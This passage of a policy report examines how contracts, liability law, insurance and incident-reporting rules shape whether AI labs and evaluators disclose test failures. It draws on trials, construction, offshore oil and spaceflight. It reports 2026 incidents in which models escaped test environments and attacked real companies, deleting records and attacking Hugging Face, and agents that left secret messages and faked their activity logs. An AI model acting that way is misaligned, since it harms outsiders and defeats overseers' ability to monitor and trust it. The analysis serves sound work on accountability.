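| Sponsor drafts the manuscript | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| Sponsor inserts its own statistical analyses | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Researchers can't share data with others after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

A university could therefore refuse a veto and still accept terms that would make it hard for anyone else to check the results. Signing the contract didn't always prevent disputes, and 17% of the administrators reported one in the previous year over control of data or access to it.

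The survey recorded what administrators said they would accept, and their standards may have been less strict in practice. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda et al., 2016) examined the protocols, or detailed plans, of 647 industry-sponsored randomised trials. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved the trials between 2000 and 2003. Of these protocols, 456 mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of those (86%), the sponsor had the right to disapprove a manuscript or at least to review it. Only 39 placed no constraint on publication.

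The 86% figure combines vetoes with review rights, and review rights can be harmless. It also doesn't measure how often sponsors used either. Some trials were never published, but that happens for many reasons, including researchers losing interest in a dull result.

Readers of the published trials usually couldn't tell that such an agreement existed. Kasenda and colleagues found publications for 268 of the trials whose agreements they could read, and 197 of those publications (74%) didn't mention the agreement. In 25 cases, the authors' statements suggested that nothing had restricted them, but 18 of the corresponding protocols contained restrictions. METR, by contrast, tells readers about a lab's veto.

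Universities also have other sources of income, and their researchers need publications for their careers. A commercial AI evaluator may have neither reason to resist a veto. Missing results are also easier to notice in medicine. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish trials that weren't entered in a public registry before patients enrolled, so anyone can look up a registered trial and ask what happened to it. There appears to be no similar public list of the tests that AI labs commission, so outsiders can't count the reports that a lab has blocked.

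## What happens when companies agree in advance not to blame each other?

No-blame clauses might affect what companies reveal after a failure, as privilege and publication clauses do. Companies in construction, offshore oil and spaceflight have used them or similar waivers for decades. Companies that sign them seem to sue each other less, but there is much less evidence that they admit more mistakes. Offshore and space companies adopted them mainly to settle who would bear which loss.

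### How a construction alliance works

In a construction alliance, a project's owner and its main designers and builders run the work as one team and share the financial result. BP pioneered the approach in the North Sea in the early 1990s, and Australian governments adopted it. By 2009 alliances made up a third of Australia's public infrastructure projects by value, according to the Victorian Department of Treasury and Finance's *In Pursuit of Additional Value* (2009). The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Alliance Agreement* (2025) adapts the Australian guidelines for other countries.

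The Australian Department of Infrastructure and Regional Development's *Guide to Alliance Contracting* (2015) explains that the owner pays the contractors' direct costs plus a fee for overheads and profit. The parties also agree on a target cost. Most alliances have split any saving or overrun equally between the owner and the contractors, with a cap on the contractors' losses. Suppose the target is $100 million and the contractors' losses are capped at their $8 million fee. If the project costs $110 million, they lose $5 million. If it costs $130 million, they lose $8 million and the owner bears the other $22 million. Up to the cap, one company's mistake costs its partners money too, so they all have a reason to help fix it.

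The department's model contract, the *Project Alliance Agreement* (2015), commits the parties to a "no-blame" culture for "disputes, errors, mistakes, Defects, poor performance" and similar issues. They agree to "no litigation or arbitration between them", and release each other from the legal consequences of failing to perform. They can still sue over

- wilful default,
- a breach of the law, unless the owner decides otherwise,
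- a legal right that no contract can remove, and
- a failure to pay an indemnity promised in the contract.

Wilful default includes fraud and deliberate breaches committed with reckless or calculated disregard for the consequences. It excludes "any error of judgment, mistake, act or omission, whether negligent or not", if the party acted in good faith. The contract therefore excuses negligence but does not limit liability for wilful default.

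Two other clauses more directly affect whether incidents surface. Each party must immediately notify the others of anything that could become an issue between them. Each must also open its project records to the others on request, except for legally privileged material. A company that deliberately hid an honest mistake would break the notification clause, and hiding it could itself be a wilful default.

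The model contract gives contractors much less protection against losing future business, the R in the earlier inequality. It expressly lets the owner and other government agencies consider a contractor's performance when they award future work, so an owner that can't sue over an honest mistake in a weld can still give the next job to somebody else. The no-blame promise may also be less secure outside Australia. The law firm Hill Dickinson has warned that there is little precedent on whether UK courts would enforce it.

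### Fewer lawsuits, but not necessarily more reports

The Department of Treasury and Finance surveyed 46 alliances, studied 14 in detail, and found no sign of any dispute between owner and contractors that had to be taken outside the alliance. *Longitudinal Study of Performance in Large Australasian Public Sector Infrastructure Alliances 2008‐2013* (Walker, Harley and Mills, 2013) covered 60 alliances and also listed the absence of litigation among the benefits.

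This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the parties had promised not to litigate. Both studies also relied heavily on what participants said about their own projects, and Walker and colleagues recruited theirs largely through the alliancing industry's association, which helped fund the research. Participants can overrate their projects, as they seem to have done in the Victorian study, where they rated their alliances' results as outstanding but the researchers found little indication that this was true.

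Alliances did less well on cost. In the Victorian study, their costs rose by an average of 45–55% between business case and completion, compared with about 20% under traditional contracts. But costs had already risen by 35–45% by the time the parties agreed on a target, so most of the increase came from poor early estimates rather than from companies spending carelessly because nobody could sue them. The comparison is also uneven because governments tended to choose alliances for complex or urgent projects. Of the 50 projects for which Walker and colleagues had figures, 26 finished below their first target, 22 above it and two on it. Finishing below target may reflect good work or a generous target.

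Neither study counted the errors that companies reported to each other. The most useful evidence on that comes from the Barwon Water Alliance, a A$375 million programme of 129 water projects in Victoria that began in 2009. *Praxis of Rework Mitigation in Construction* (Love, Ackermann and colleagues, 2016) describes the alliance's trouble with rework, which means redoing work that was done wrong the first time. By 2011 rework was delaying projects by three weeks on average, yet the contractors had formally reported no quality failures. The alliance's managers knew from their own inspections that this was wrong. The researchers attributed the lack of reports largely to fear of blame and reputational damage.

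One of the alliance's partners hired these contractors by tender, and they did about 90% of the work, according to the Australian Water Association's *How much is rework costing your water business?*. The contractors made most of the mistakes, but they were not partners in the alliance, so a no-blame agreement among the three partners would not have protected them. The construction company, which was a partner, also tended to avoid issuing reports of faulty work because it thought they reflected badly on its management.

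The alliance had already worked hard to get safety incidents reported, and that reporting had improved. People working under the same contract were therefore fairly open about safety incidents but silent about another kind of failure.

From 2011 the alliance held forums with an independent facilitator, replaced its manuals with flow charts and began to choose contractors more for their ability than their price. *Building absorptive capacity in an alliance* (Love, Teo and colleagues, 2016) reports that staff recorded 1,063 lessons from 88 projects over the life of the programme. About 60% led to action, including changes to design guides, specifications and procedures. Under the new approach, however, a worker could lose their job for failing to report a quality failure.

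Safety incidents and near misses fell from eight a month to five, according to the Australian Water Association. As in aviation, a lower count could mean fewer incidents or fewer reports, although the push for openness makes the second less likely. This is one case with no comparison group, and some of the researchers worked for the alliance or advised it. Still, it suggests that a promise not to sue does little to encourage reporting unless it reaches the people doing the work and their managers want to hear bad news.

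### A duty to warn that leaves liability alone

The NEC contracts, standard contracts that the UK's Institution of Civil Engineers first published in the 1990s, separate giving notice of a problem from assigning blame for it, without requiring either side to waive its claims. Under the main construction contract, the contractor and the client's project manager must each warn the other as soon as they learn of anything that could raise the price, delay completion or make the finished works perform worse. The matter goes into a shared register, and either can call a meeting to look for a solution.

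A contractor can warn of a problem before anyone has worked out whose fault it is, because the warning does not determine who caused the problem or who will pay for it. A contractor that wants more money or time has to claim it separately, generally within eight weeks of learning of the event.

The contract also penalises contractors financially for reporting a problem late. Suppose a contractor finds soft ground in March, when changing the design would cost £20,000, but says nothing until June, when the repair costs £100,000. If the client bears the risk of bad ground, the project manager can assess the claim as though the contractor had given warning in March. The contractor then recovers £20,000 and loses the other £80,000. The penalty depends only on the delay, so it doesn't discourage the contractor from admitting an error promptly.

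The same rule could work for an evaluator that finds an open network path, since a day's delay may allow hundreds more test runs. But the rule covers only problems that affect the project. A break-in at an outside company might not change the price, the schedule or the test results, so the contract would need to list harm to outsiders as a separate reason to warn. No controlled study appears to have measured whether the NEC duty gets problems reported earlier.

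### Offshore oil and the Deepwater Horizon

Offshore companies commonly use **knock-for-knock** agreements, in which each side bears the cost of injuries to its own people and damage to its own property, regardless of who was at fault. If a supply boat hits a platform, the two owners each pay for their own repairs. They can start those repairs without first arguing about fault, and each can insure what it owns. They usually allocate liability for pollution separately, according to where it came from.

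The best-known test followed the blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010. The blowout killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and released oil for 87 days. Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had cemented the well. In its contract with BP, Transocean accepted responsibility for pollution that began on or above the water's surface, such as fuel leaking from the rig. BP accepted responsibility for the rest, "without regard for negligence of any party or parties".

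In January 2012 Judge Carl Barbier, of the federal court in New Orleans, largely upheld this arrangement. BP had to cover Transocean against outsiders' claims for compensation over oil from the well, even if Transocean had been grossly negligent. He made a similar ruling for Halliburton a few days later. But he excluded two kinds of payment:

- **punitive damages**, which courts award to punish conduct and not to compensate a victim, and
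- civil penalties under the Clean Water Act, because they would deter little if the polluter could pass them on.

The judge also left open whether the contractors could lose their protection altogether. BP argued that Transocean had broken the contract in ways that increased BP's risk, and that Halliburton had committed fraud over the cement.

The companies still had a great deal to gain by blaming each other. The maximum civil penalty was $1,100 a barrel for an ordinary spill and $4,300 for one that resulted from gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Punitive damages also depended on how badly each company had behaved. Fishing businesses, hotels and state governments had not signed the contracts, so they could sue anyone they held responsible. In 2011 BP sued Transocean for $40 billion.

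After a long trial, Barbier ruled in September 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent and the other two companies negligent. He assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, and held that the indemnities were enforceable against BP. The three companies settled their remaining claims against each other in 2015, five years after the blowout. The indemnities had moved a large part of the bill to BP as intended, but a court still had to decide who was at fault.

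The indemnities also did not ensure that the companies shared what they knew. The presidential commission that investigated the spill reported in 2011 that a Halliburton laboratory test in February 2010 had suggested the planned cement would be unstable. Halliburton sent BP the data in March, but the commission found no sign that Halliburton had pointed out the problem or that BP had asked about it. Transocean had nearly lost control of a North Sea well in similar circumstances in December 2009. It prepared a presentation on the lessons, but the presentation never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

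After the blowout, Halliburton employees deleted computer simulations of the cement job that weakened the company's public criticism of BP's well design. In 2013 the company pleaded guilty to destroying evidence. Nobody can tell how the three companies would have behaved without the indemnities, but even very broad protection from outsiders' claims left some people with a reason to hide things.

### Cross-waivers in spaceflight

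The 1998 agreement that governs the International Space Station contains a **cross-waiver**, under which each partner government gives up claims against the others, and against their contractors and staff, for damage arising from work on the station. Each government must also require its own contractors to make the same promise. The stated aim is to encourage participation in space activities. The waiver does not cover wilful misconduct, intellectual property, or claims by injured people and their families.

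US law requires similar promises for commercial launches. The launch company, its customers and their contractors each agree to take responsibility for their own property losses and for injuries to their own employees. People on the ground who haven't signed an agreement can still bring claims.

The exceptions can still lead to litigation. In March 1990 a wiring error left a satellite owned by Intelsat, a telecommunications organisation, stuck in a low orbit. Intelsat and Martin Marietta, which had built the rocket, went to court. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that their contract barred a claim for ordinary negligence but allowed one for gross negligence to continue. The two sides then had to argue over how careless Martin Marietta had been, much as in the dispute over the Macondo well. A lab and an evaluator that excluded gross negligence from a waiver could expect the same argument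 after a serious break-in.

The FAA's licensing rules, not the waivers, require American launch companies to report accidents. Companies must notify the agency within 24 hours, or immediately if somebody has died or been seriously hurt, and send a preliminary written report within five days. Since the reporting duty and the waivers apply to the same launches, the number of reports can't show whether the waivers made anyone more candid.

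### Do waivers make companies careless?

The Australian government takes the risk of moral hazard seriously. In its guide, the Department of Infrastructure and Regional Development warned that contractors may send their best people to projects where they have more to lose. It also quoted the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, which was concerned that alliances have the "potential to put off rather than deal with risk issues early". If the Commission is right, sharing losses could delay bad news as well as make companies less careful.

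The evidence from the Deepwater Horizon is mixed. Transocean was negligent while protected against most pollution claims, as the moral-hazard argument would predict. But BP was not careful enough either, even though it had agreed to pay for oil pollution from the well, and it received more than twice as much of the blame as Transocean.

Knock-for-knock agreements also leave each company with a good deal to lose. Transocean lost its rig and nine of its employees. A satellite's owner loses the satellite if it makes a bad connection to the rocket. A company whose own people and equipment are at risk still has reasons to be careful under a waiver, although insurance may weaken the financial ones.

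Car insurance provides more direct evidence about the effect of limiting lawsuits. Some US states adopted no-fault systems, in which drivers' own insurers pay for many injuries and the right to sue is restricted. Elisabeth Landes (1982) and Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001) estimated that these laws increased fatal accidents, but David Loughran (2001), at RAND, found no significant effect. Drivers are mostly strangers with no contract between them, so this evidence is only suggestive for an evaluator, but it is a reason not to assume that waivers have no effect on care.

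No study appears to have compared similar companies with and without a waiver by counting the errors they reported to each other, to victims or to the public. The evidence on alliances includes figures on cost and disputes and a few detailed case studies. The evidence on offshore oil and spaceflight is mainly contracts, court rulings and accident investigations.

### How AI testing differs

The conditions that make these agreements workable are only partly present when a lab hires an evaluator.

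| Condition | Construction alliance | Offshore drilling | Spaceflight | AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the relationship | Several years, or 5–10 for a programme | Often months or years | Years of preparation, decades for the space station | Often days for one test, though labs reuse evaluators |
| Number of suppliers | A few partners and many subcontractors | Few for deep water | Few | Few for advanced cyber tests |
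| Harm to outsiders | Usually smaller than the partners' own losses | Can be far larger | Rare but potentially very large | Can be most of the harm |
| Who holds the records | Open to all partners | Spread among the companies | Spread among the companies, with reports to the regulator | The lab, the evaluator or both |

The third row shows the main obstacle to copying knock-for-knock. When a model breaks out of a test environment and deletes an outside company's database, the evaluator's own computers may be undamaged. If the lab also took on all claims from outsiders, the evaluator would have little to lose except its reputation and future work. An alliance that shared the outsiders' claims would leave both companies with some money to lose, but would also give both a reason to say nothing to the victim.

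Long relationships help because partners who expect to deal with each other again can reward openness with more work. A lab and an evaluator may have a long relationship even if each test takes only two or three days. The effect of having few suppliers is less clear, because labs and evaluators are both hard to replace.

A full alliance would probably be excessive for most AI testing. According to the Australian guide, alliances are generally unsuitable for simple projects worth less than A$50 million, because they take a lot of senior staff time to set up. A lab and an evaluator could instead borrow the alliance's open-book clause. If the lab can read the evaluator's network logs and the evaluator can read the lab's transcripts, either can find a break-in without waiting for the other to admit it. OpenAI's zero-retention arrangements would limit this, because the lab would have no transcripts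 to share. Barwon Water's managers could similarly inspect the pipes themselves, so they knew that a count of zero faults was wrong.

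## Which duties, claims and insurance terms can a lab and an evaluator not contract away?

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. A lab and an evaluator can agree on which of them will pay for a break-in, but the company whose server the model entered keeps its claims against both. They also cannot waive criminal liability or a legal duty to report. Their insurers may refuse to cover promises they made to each other.

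### Whom can the victim sue?

The freight company in the earlier example lost $2 million when a model deleted its records. It could sue the lab, the evaluator or both, most likely for negligence.

The case against the evaluator is simpler, since the evaluator left a network open and didn't check it. The lab switched off its model's safeguards, and in a case like Anthropic's it also wrote the incorrect prompt. The freight company might struggle to recover its loss, because many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. A court might have to decide whether deleted records count as damaged property.

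Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on who pays for harm by a rogue AI agent or how careful its developer has to be. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questioned whether negligence is an adequate basis for such claims if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. A victim could then lose even if nobody disputed which model did the damage. But jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of weak safeguards, according to Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*. Negligence fits the break-ins through Irregular's network fairly well, because closing an open connection is ordinary care. It fits less well when a model escapes through a flaw that nobody knew about, as OpenAI's models did before they attacked Hugging Face.

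Suppose the freight company wins, and the court puts 60% of the fault on the evaluator and 40% on the lab. The evaluator has promised to indemnify the lab in full but has only $900,000. In some states the freight company can collect the whole award from either defendant, and in others each defendant owes only its own share.

| State rule | Lab bears | Evaluator bears | Freight company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
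| Either defendant owes the whole loss | $1.1 million | $900,000 | Nothing |
| Each defendant owes only its share | $800,000 | $900,000 | $300,000 |

In the first row, the lab pays $2 million and recovers what it can from the evaluator. In the second, the evaluator spends all its money on the freight company's claim and has none left for the indemnity. The indemnity does not give the lab a defence against the freight company in either case.

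An indemnity may not cover every payment. Courts often refuse to enforce one for deliberate wrongdoing, and the judge in the Deepwater Horizon case ruled that the indemnity there did not cover punitive damages or civil penalties.

It isn't clear whether any of the 2026 victims will sue. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer when Martin asked whether affected organisations were considering legal action.

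### When does a failed test become computer misuse?

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. Victims who lost at least $5,000 within a year can sue under the Act, but they have to prove intent. A company that lacked intent has an answer to a hacking charge, but it can still have been negligent. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that companies mostly bear no responsibility for break-ins by their agents. The paper bases this on its claim that there is no clear responsible party when an AI system acts by itself.

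Liability under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also depends on a person's state of mind. Under section 1, it is an offence to make a computer perform a function in order to gain access to a program or data if the person knows the access is unauthorised. The person needn't have a particular computer in mind. Section 3 deals with impairing a computer. Recklessness about the damage is enough, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised.

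Only someone entitled to control a system can authorise access to it. A lab can let an evaluator use its model, and an evaluator can let the model attack the evaluator's own machines. Neither can authorise access to the freight company's server, however broadly they word the contract.

According to the companies, the staff involved in Irregular's tests meant the models to attack invented targets and didn't know that the models could reach real ones. If so, a prosecution would be difficult in either country. Anthropic later found that its models had discounted evidence that their targets were real, but this makes little difference because both laws concern what a person knew or intended. The AI Security Institute's case is slightly less clear because its staff knew that the agents had internet access, though they had also listed the systems that the agents were allowed to attack.

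If an evaluator learns from the logs that the model is inside a real company's server and lets the run continue, it can no longer say that it didn't know. This gives it a strong reason to stop the run immediately, but may also make a nervous manager reluctant to record exactly when staff understood what they were seeing.

Congress may expand liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties were pushing to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. An evaluator could count as a user, since it runs the model.

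### Who has to report an incident?

Several governments now require or request reports of serious AI incidents. Almost all these rules apply to the company that developed the model.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Duty on an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death, injury or catastrophe in specified cases, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
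| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | None |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | None |
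| White House statement, October 2026 | AI companies | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately | Unclear |
| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Voluntary | An agent compromises its operator's controls | Voluntary | Voluntary |

**California.** Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

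- someone tampers with or steals the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

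A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. An evaluator may report an incident as a member of the public but doesn't have to.

The break-ins through Irregular's network don't appear to meet any part of this definition. Nobody was hurt, the known damage was far below $1 billion, and the models attacked outsiders instead of deceiving their developers. The AI Security Institute's case doesn't meet it either, because the agent invented people to deceive a software maintainer, not the lab that built it. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also reported that the law did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

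The Hugging Face attack is a closer case. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the fourth category to it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought OpenAI's models might have used deception, and that the test arguably wasn't designed to elicit it. But they doubted that an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. On August 10, a state official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, according to Mission Local, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes deception much easier to prove, but the question of catastrophic risk remains. A developer may therefore need a long investigation to find out whether it had to report within 15 days.

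The New York and Illinois laws shorten the deadline, but only for incidents that fall within the definition. They probably would not have covered the 2026 break-ins even if they had already been in force.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, includes harm that a system causes indirectly. The worst break-in through Irregular's network might qualify as serious harm to property, because the model deleted records. The model also downloaded user data in bulk, which could breach EU data-protection law if the data concerned people in Europe. The incidents in which a model caused little or no damage fit the definition less easily. The European Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance isn't binding.

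The voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two days for critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by July 24. If the five-day limit applied to them, its report would have been due by about July 29, the day before it published. Anthropic hasn't said whether it filed one.

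The European rules require more detail than California's. The initial report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then updates it every four weeks and files a final report, including a root-cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. California requires little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

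OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but other companies may notice that OpenAI reported and is now under investigation.

**The US federal government.** On October 9, 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. Anthropic had just reported that one of its models had submitted visa applications through a real State Department website. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. It called notification "not optional" but named no penalty and no law that created the duty. The task force referred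 to companies and "their models", so it probably meant labs, not evaluators.

A few days later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that covers many more incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a control incident under this guidance occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and thereby undermines the limits or oversight its operator had set up. Nobody outside has to be harmed. The Hugging Face attack clearly qualifies, and so probably does the AI Security Institute's case, in which agents went beyond a written list of targets. The break-ins through Irregular's network are difficult to classify because nobody had configured the isolation controls, so the models had none to break. They might still count as "near-misses", which the guidance defines as events that created a foreseeable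 risk of a control incident.

By mid-November the task force had apparently softened its approach, advising agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent. If that account is right, reporting would be less risky for a lab, but the freight company could still sue.

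### What the reporting rules leave out

Most of these reports go to a government office, and the victim may never see them. California exempts them from public-records requests and will publish only anonymous totals. The White House statement is an exception: the task force said it expected Anthropic to be open with the affected organisations and the public. Without a firm duty, notice can be slow. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised.

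The deadlines also start only when a company discovers the incident or becomes aware of it. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before any such deadline would have started. Outsourcing can add to the delay. If an evaluator finds a reportable incident and says nothing for a month, the lab's 15-day deadline in California still hasn't started. Possibly nobody has to tell the lab unless the contract requires the evaluator to.

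GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve. The law would then cover failed tests, but it would still not apply to evaluators if it required only developers to report.

A wider duty would also produce more evidence for lawsuits. Hoefer points out that a report detailing what failed and who knew about it could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to safety engineers. California's exemption keeps a report from people who request public records, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering the lab to hand over its copy.

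### Which secrets can an employee reveal?

SB 53 bars frontier developers from signing contracts that prevent certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside evaluator's staff normally aren't covered, because they aren't the developer's employees and the evaluator isn't a frontier developer itself. An incident such as a deleted database would also rarely count as a catastrophic danger.

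Other laws protect more people. California's general whistleblower law covers employees of other companies who report suspected violations of the law to the government. A federal trade secrets law gives employees, contractors and consultants immunity for revealing a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. An evaluator's engineer may therefore have some protection, depending on where they work and whether the incident involved a breach of the law.

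These laws mainly protect individuals who go to the authorities. An evaluator that breaks a confidentiality clause to warn the freight company usually can't rely on them. It would need an exception in the contract, or a court ruling that enforcing the clause would be against public policy.

Companies listed on a US stock exchange must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and information, so it is more likely to apply to a listed victim than to the lab whose model broke in.

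A listed lab also can't mislead its investors, whatever it has promised an evaluator. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over claims that it had described security problems as a future risk when it already knew of one. But a break-in that causes little damage is unlikely to be material to a company of Google's size. In the summer of 2026 Google was listed and Anthropic was still private, yet Google was much slower to make its case public.

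### How can insurance discourage candour?

Nobody outside the companies involved in the 2026 incidents knows what insurance they had. An evaluator would usually want errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services. Liability policies commonly forbid the policyholder to admit liability, promise payment or settle without the insurer's consent. So an evaluator that tells the freight company "this was our fault, and we'll pay" could lose its cover for that payment. Michigan's hospital could make early offers partly because it owned its insurer.

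*When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026) explains that errors-and-omissions policies usually pay for claims made while the policy is in force, even if the mistake happened earlier. Suppose an evaluator's policy ends on August 31 and it discovers the break-in on August 20. Many policies let it report the circumstances before the policy ends, so that a later claim falls under that policy. If it says nothing and renews, the next policy will often exclude the problem because the evaluator already knew about it. These terms encourage an evaluator to notify its insurer quickly but privately. They also favour an evaluator that hasn't read its logs, because it doesn't yet know of any problem it would have to report.

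Insurers can also treat statements on a company's insurance application as guarantees and use them to deny a claim, as Zorz discussed in an interview with David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders. If an evaluator had stated on its application that it verified its isolation before every test, a candid report that nobody had done so would help the freight company prove negligence and help the insurer refuse to pay.

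Liability policies also commonly exclude liability that the policyholder took on by contract and wouldn't otherwise have had. In a state where each defendant owes only its share, the evaluator in the earlier example would owe the freight company $1.2 million for its own fault. Its indemnity makes it responsible for the lab's $800,000 as well, and the insurer could refuse to cover that part. The lab may then have to rely on what the evaluator, a small company, can pay from its own funds, even if the indemnity looks generous.

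Some insurers have begun to exclude AI altogether. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A broad exclusion could leave an AI evaluator with little useful cover. It might also give the evaluator a financial reason to emphasise that "an engineer left a network open" rather than that "the model chose to attack a real company", even if both were true, because the first sounds more like an insured mistake.

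### Why a no-blame clause can leave a loss uninsured

Liability insurance generally pays what the policyholder is legally liable to pay. Under a no-blame clause, the lab has given up its claim for an honest mistake, so the evaluator has no liability to the lab for an insurer to cover. That is harmless if the lab has agreed to bear its own loss, but not if the two have agreed to share losses. Suppose a failed test wastes $400,000 of the lab's work, and the evaluator has promised to pay half of any such loss regardless of fault. The evaluator owes $200,000, but an ordinary liability policy may not pay any of it, because the evaluator would not owe the money without that promise.

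The lab's own insurer may also object, because the clause removes its usual right to sue whoever caused a loss it has paid for. Many policies let the policyholder waive such claims before a loss but not afterwards, so the lab should check its policy before signing. On some construction projects, the parties avoid both problems by buying a single policy that covers the project's losses without requiring anyone to prove fault. A lab and an evaluator could look for a similar policy, though it would cover their own losses more easily than the freight company's.

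### Would strict liability make labs more open?

Under **strict liability**, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, just as a tiger's owner does. In July, Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposed applying the rules for exceptionally dangerous activities to advanced AI, because some of its risk to digital infrastructure can't be removed. Desai, in *'Strict liability'*, argued that this would move risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reported that the idea was gaining support by October, but warned that it might not work and could restrict open-source AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, preferred to rely on existing liability law, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's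 AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, noted that Congress was drafting bills.

Strict liability could make a lab more candid. A victim would no longer have to prove carelessness, so an engineer's admission that nobody had read the logs would add little to what the lab owed. The lab and its evaluator could also compensate the victim first and argue about their shares later.

But the victim would still have to prove whose model did the damage. If it could, the lab would almost certainly have to pay, which gives the lab more reason to keep the connection hidden. The connection isn't always obvious, even to the lab. Porcaro cites a report that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

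Some invented figures show how the two effects compare. The freight company again loses $2 million, and it has a one-in-five chance of tracing the break-in if the lab stays silent. Under negligence law, it would win half the time if it traced the break-in itself, and 90% of the time if the lab had published a candid report.

| Rule | Expected cost of a candid report | Expected cost of silence | Extra cost of candour |
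|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $1.8 million | $200,000 | $1.6 million |
| Strict liability | $2 million | $400,000 | $1.6 million |

With these figures, the change makes no difference to the lab's decision. If a candid report raised the victim's chance of winning to only 70%, the extra cost of candour under negligence would fall to $1.2 million, and strict liability would discourage reports. If it raised that chance to 100%, the extra cost would be $1.8 million, and strict liability would encourage them. A higher chance of discovery makes strict liability better for reporting. If that chance were 60%, the extra cost of candour would be the same under both rules when a candid report gives the victim a 70% chance of winning.

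If strict liability applied only to labs, an evaluator that expected the lab to pay the victim might speak more freely, but the lab would have more reason to want the evaluator to stay silent. The lab could also demand a broader indemnity to pass the cost back to the evaluator, unless the new law prevented that.

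## Which contract terms would get evaluation failures disclosed?

No published contract for AI evaluators appears to cover both what the two companies should do when a test harms an outsider and who should pay. The closest proposal is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside labs. The letter, which has more than 100 signatories, proposes that labs limit non-disclosure agreements and redact reports only on named grounds and within a set time. It also proposes that evaluators keep their funding and be protected from retaliatory lawsuits when their findings are unflattering.

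The letter mainly protects an evaluator that criticises a lab. An evaluator whose own network leaked has to disclose its own failure and also consider the victim. A fuller package needs nine terms, several borrowed from aviation, construction and environmental law. The sample clauses are illustrative, and their deadlines and amounts are guesses that a real lab and evaluator would have to adjust.

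### A name beside each check

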